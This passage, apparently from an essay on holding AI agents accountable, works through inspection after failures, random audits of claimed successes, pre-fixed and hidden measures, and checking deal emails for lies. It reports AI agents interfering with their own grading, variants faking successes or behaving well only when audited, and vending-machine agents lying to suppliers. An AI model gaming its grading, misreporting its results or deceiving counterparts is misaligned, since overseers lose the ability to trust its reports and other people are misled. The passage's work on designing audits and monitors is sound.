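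MONA can also prevent a system from learning good methods that people don't understand. In a 2016 game of Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest closer monitoring instead of MONA for today's systems. They are more worried about training a system against a weak monitor, which they compare to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

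### Inspecting after a bad result

Inspection is expensive, so a sanctioner could inspect only the jobs with bad results. Suppose an AI agent does 1,000 jobs a month, 5% of them fail, and each inspection costs $20. Inspecting only the failures costs $1,000 a month, compared with $20,000 for inspecting every job. The inspector can determine whether a failure came from bad work or bad luck, much as a court does in a negligence case.

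In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend analysed a related arrangement, known as costly state verification. A borrower knows how much a business has earned, but the lender must pay to find out. With an ordinary loan, the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender examines the accounts only if the borrower doesn't pay. Falsely claiming a bad year is pointless, because the lender would then examine the accounts.

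Inspecting only after a reported bad result works for a lender because the borrower would gain by reporting one. A company that earns a fee for each case its AI agent resolves would gain by reporting a good result, so inspecting only the failures it admits would miss its false claims. Inspection after bad results is useful when the sanctioner can see those results independently, as when a shop's website goes down, though someone must still judge whether the AI system caused the problem. Under this policy, a system that gets good results by lying would never be inspected.

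### Auditing claimed successes

Random audits can deal with false claims. Suppose a false success earns a seller 1 unit, while an admitted failure earns nothing. If an audit exposes the false success, the seller forfeits the unit and pays a further 19. If auditors check a share *a* of claimed successes, a false one earns on average

(1 − *a*) × 1 − *a* × 19 = 1 − 20*a*

This is zero when *a* is 5%. Any higher rate makes false claims unprofitable, even though auditors never look at most cases.

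In the hypothetical customer service invoice, the seller charged $0.99 for each of 7,000 cases, including 1,500 in which the customer had given up. Auditing 5% would mean checking 350 cases and finding about 75 false successes. With a penalty of 20 times the fee for each false success found, the seller would lose $1,485, the same amount it had charged for all 1,500.

The calculation assumes that auditors are always right. If they recognise only half of the false successes they examine, they have to check 10% of cases. If they reject 10% of the genuine successes they examine, an honest seller loses 10% of its income on average at the 5% audit rate. Auditors also need evidence that the seller doesn't control, such as bank records or calls to customers.

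A seller can work out that cheating doesn't pay, but a developer who selects among AI variants depends on what the audits find. If the developer audits 5% of cases, a variant that fakes 20 successes has a 36% chance of escaping detection. The developer would need to combine many cases before deciding which variants to keep. It also shouldn't let the variants find out which cases it will audit, since they might behave well only in those.

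### Fixing some measures in advance and hiding others

Fixing the measure in advance, as Kazeev and Phan recommend, stops anyone from redefining success afterwards. Suppose a seller can pick the best of ten unrelated measures after a trial, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single measure chosen in advance.

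People still have to decide what the measure should be. Even a contract that counts only refunds that reach the customer wouldn't cover a harm neither side had thought of. A fixed measure also gives an AI system a target to exploit.

AI agents have already interfered with their own grading. A developer can keep some measures out of training and use them to check for problems that the training score hides. Farquhar and colleagues used tests kept out of training and found that the model with the higher training score wrote worse programs.

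Repeatedly discarding the variants that fail a hidden check turns the check into another form of selection. Suppose it catches 90% of cheating variants and passes every honest one. If half of the variants cheat, only 9% of those that pass are cheats. If 95% cheat, the share rises to 66%. The developer would then do better to investigate why training produces so many cheats than to keep training new variants until one passes. A hidden check can also miss the same faults as the public measure.

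### Good results reached by unacceptable means

Auditors who check only whether a success is real would approve the vending machine agents that lied to suppliers. To catch such lies, people have to read the emails from successful deals, which can take a long time. If an agent lies in one of every 100 successful deals, an auditor who reads the emails from 50 has a 39% chance of seeing a lie. Reading about 300 raises the chance to 95%. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises the lie. An AI system could do the first reading, but someone would have to check how many lies it missed.

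People also have to decide which methods are unacceptable. Kazeev and Phan would allow an assistant to write a persuasive sales pitch but not to invent a customer's testimonial. Both might increase sales. An invented testimonial can read like a real one, so the auditor might have to contact the customer to check it.
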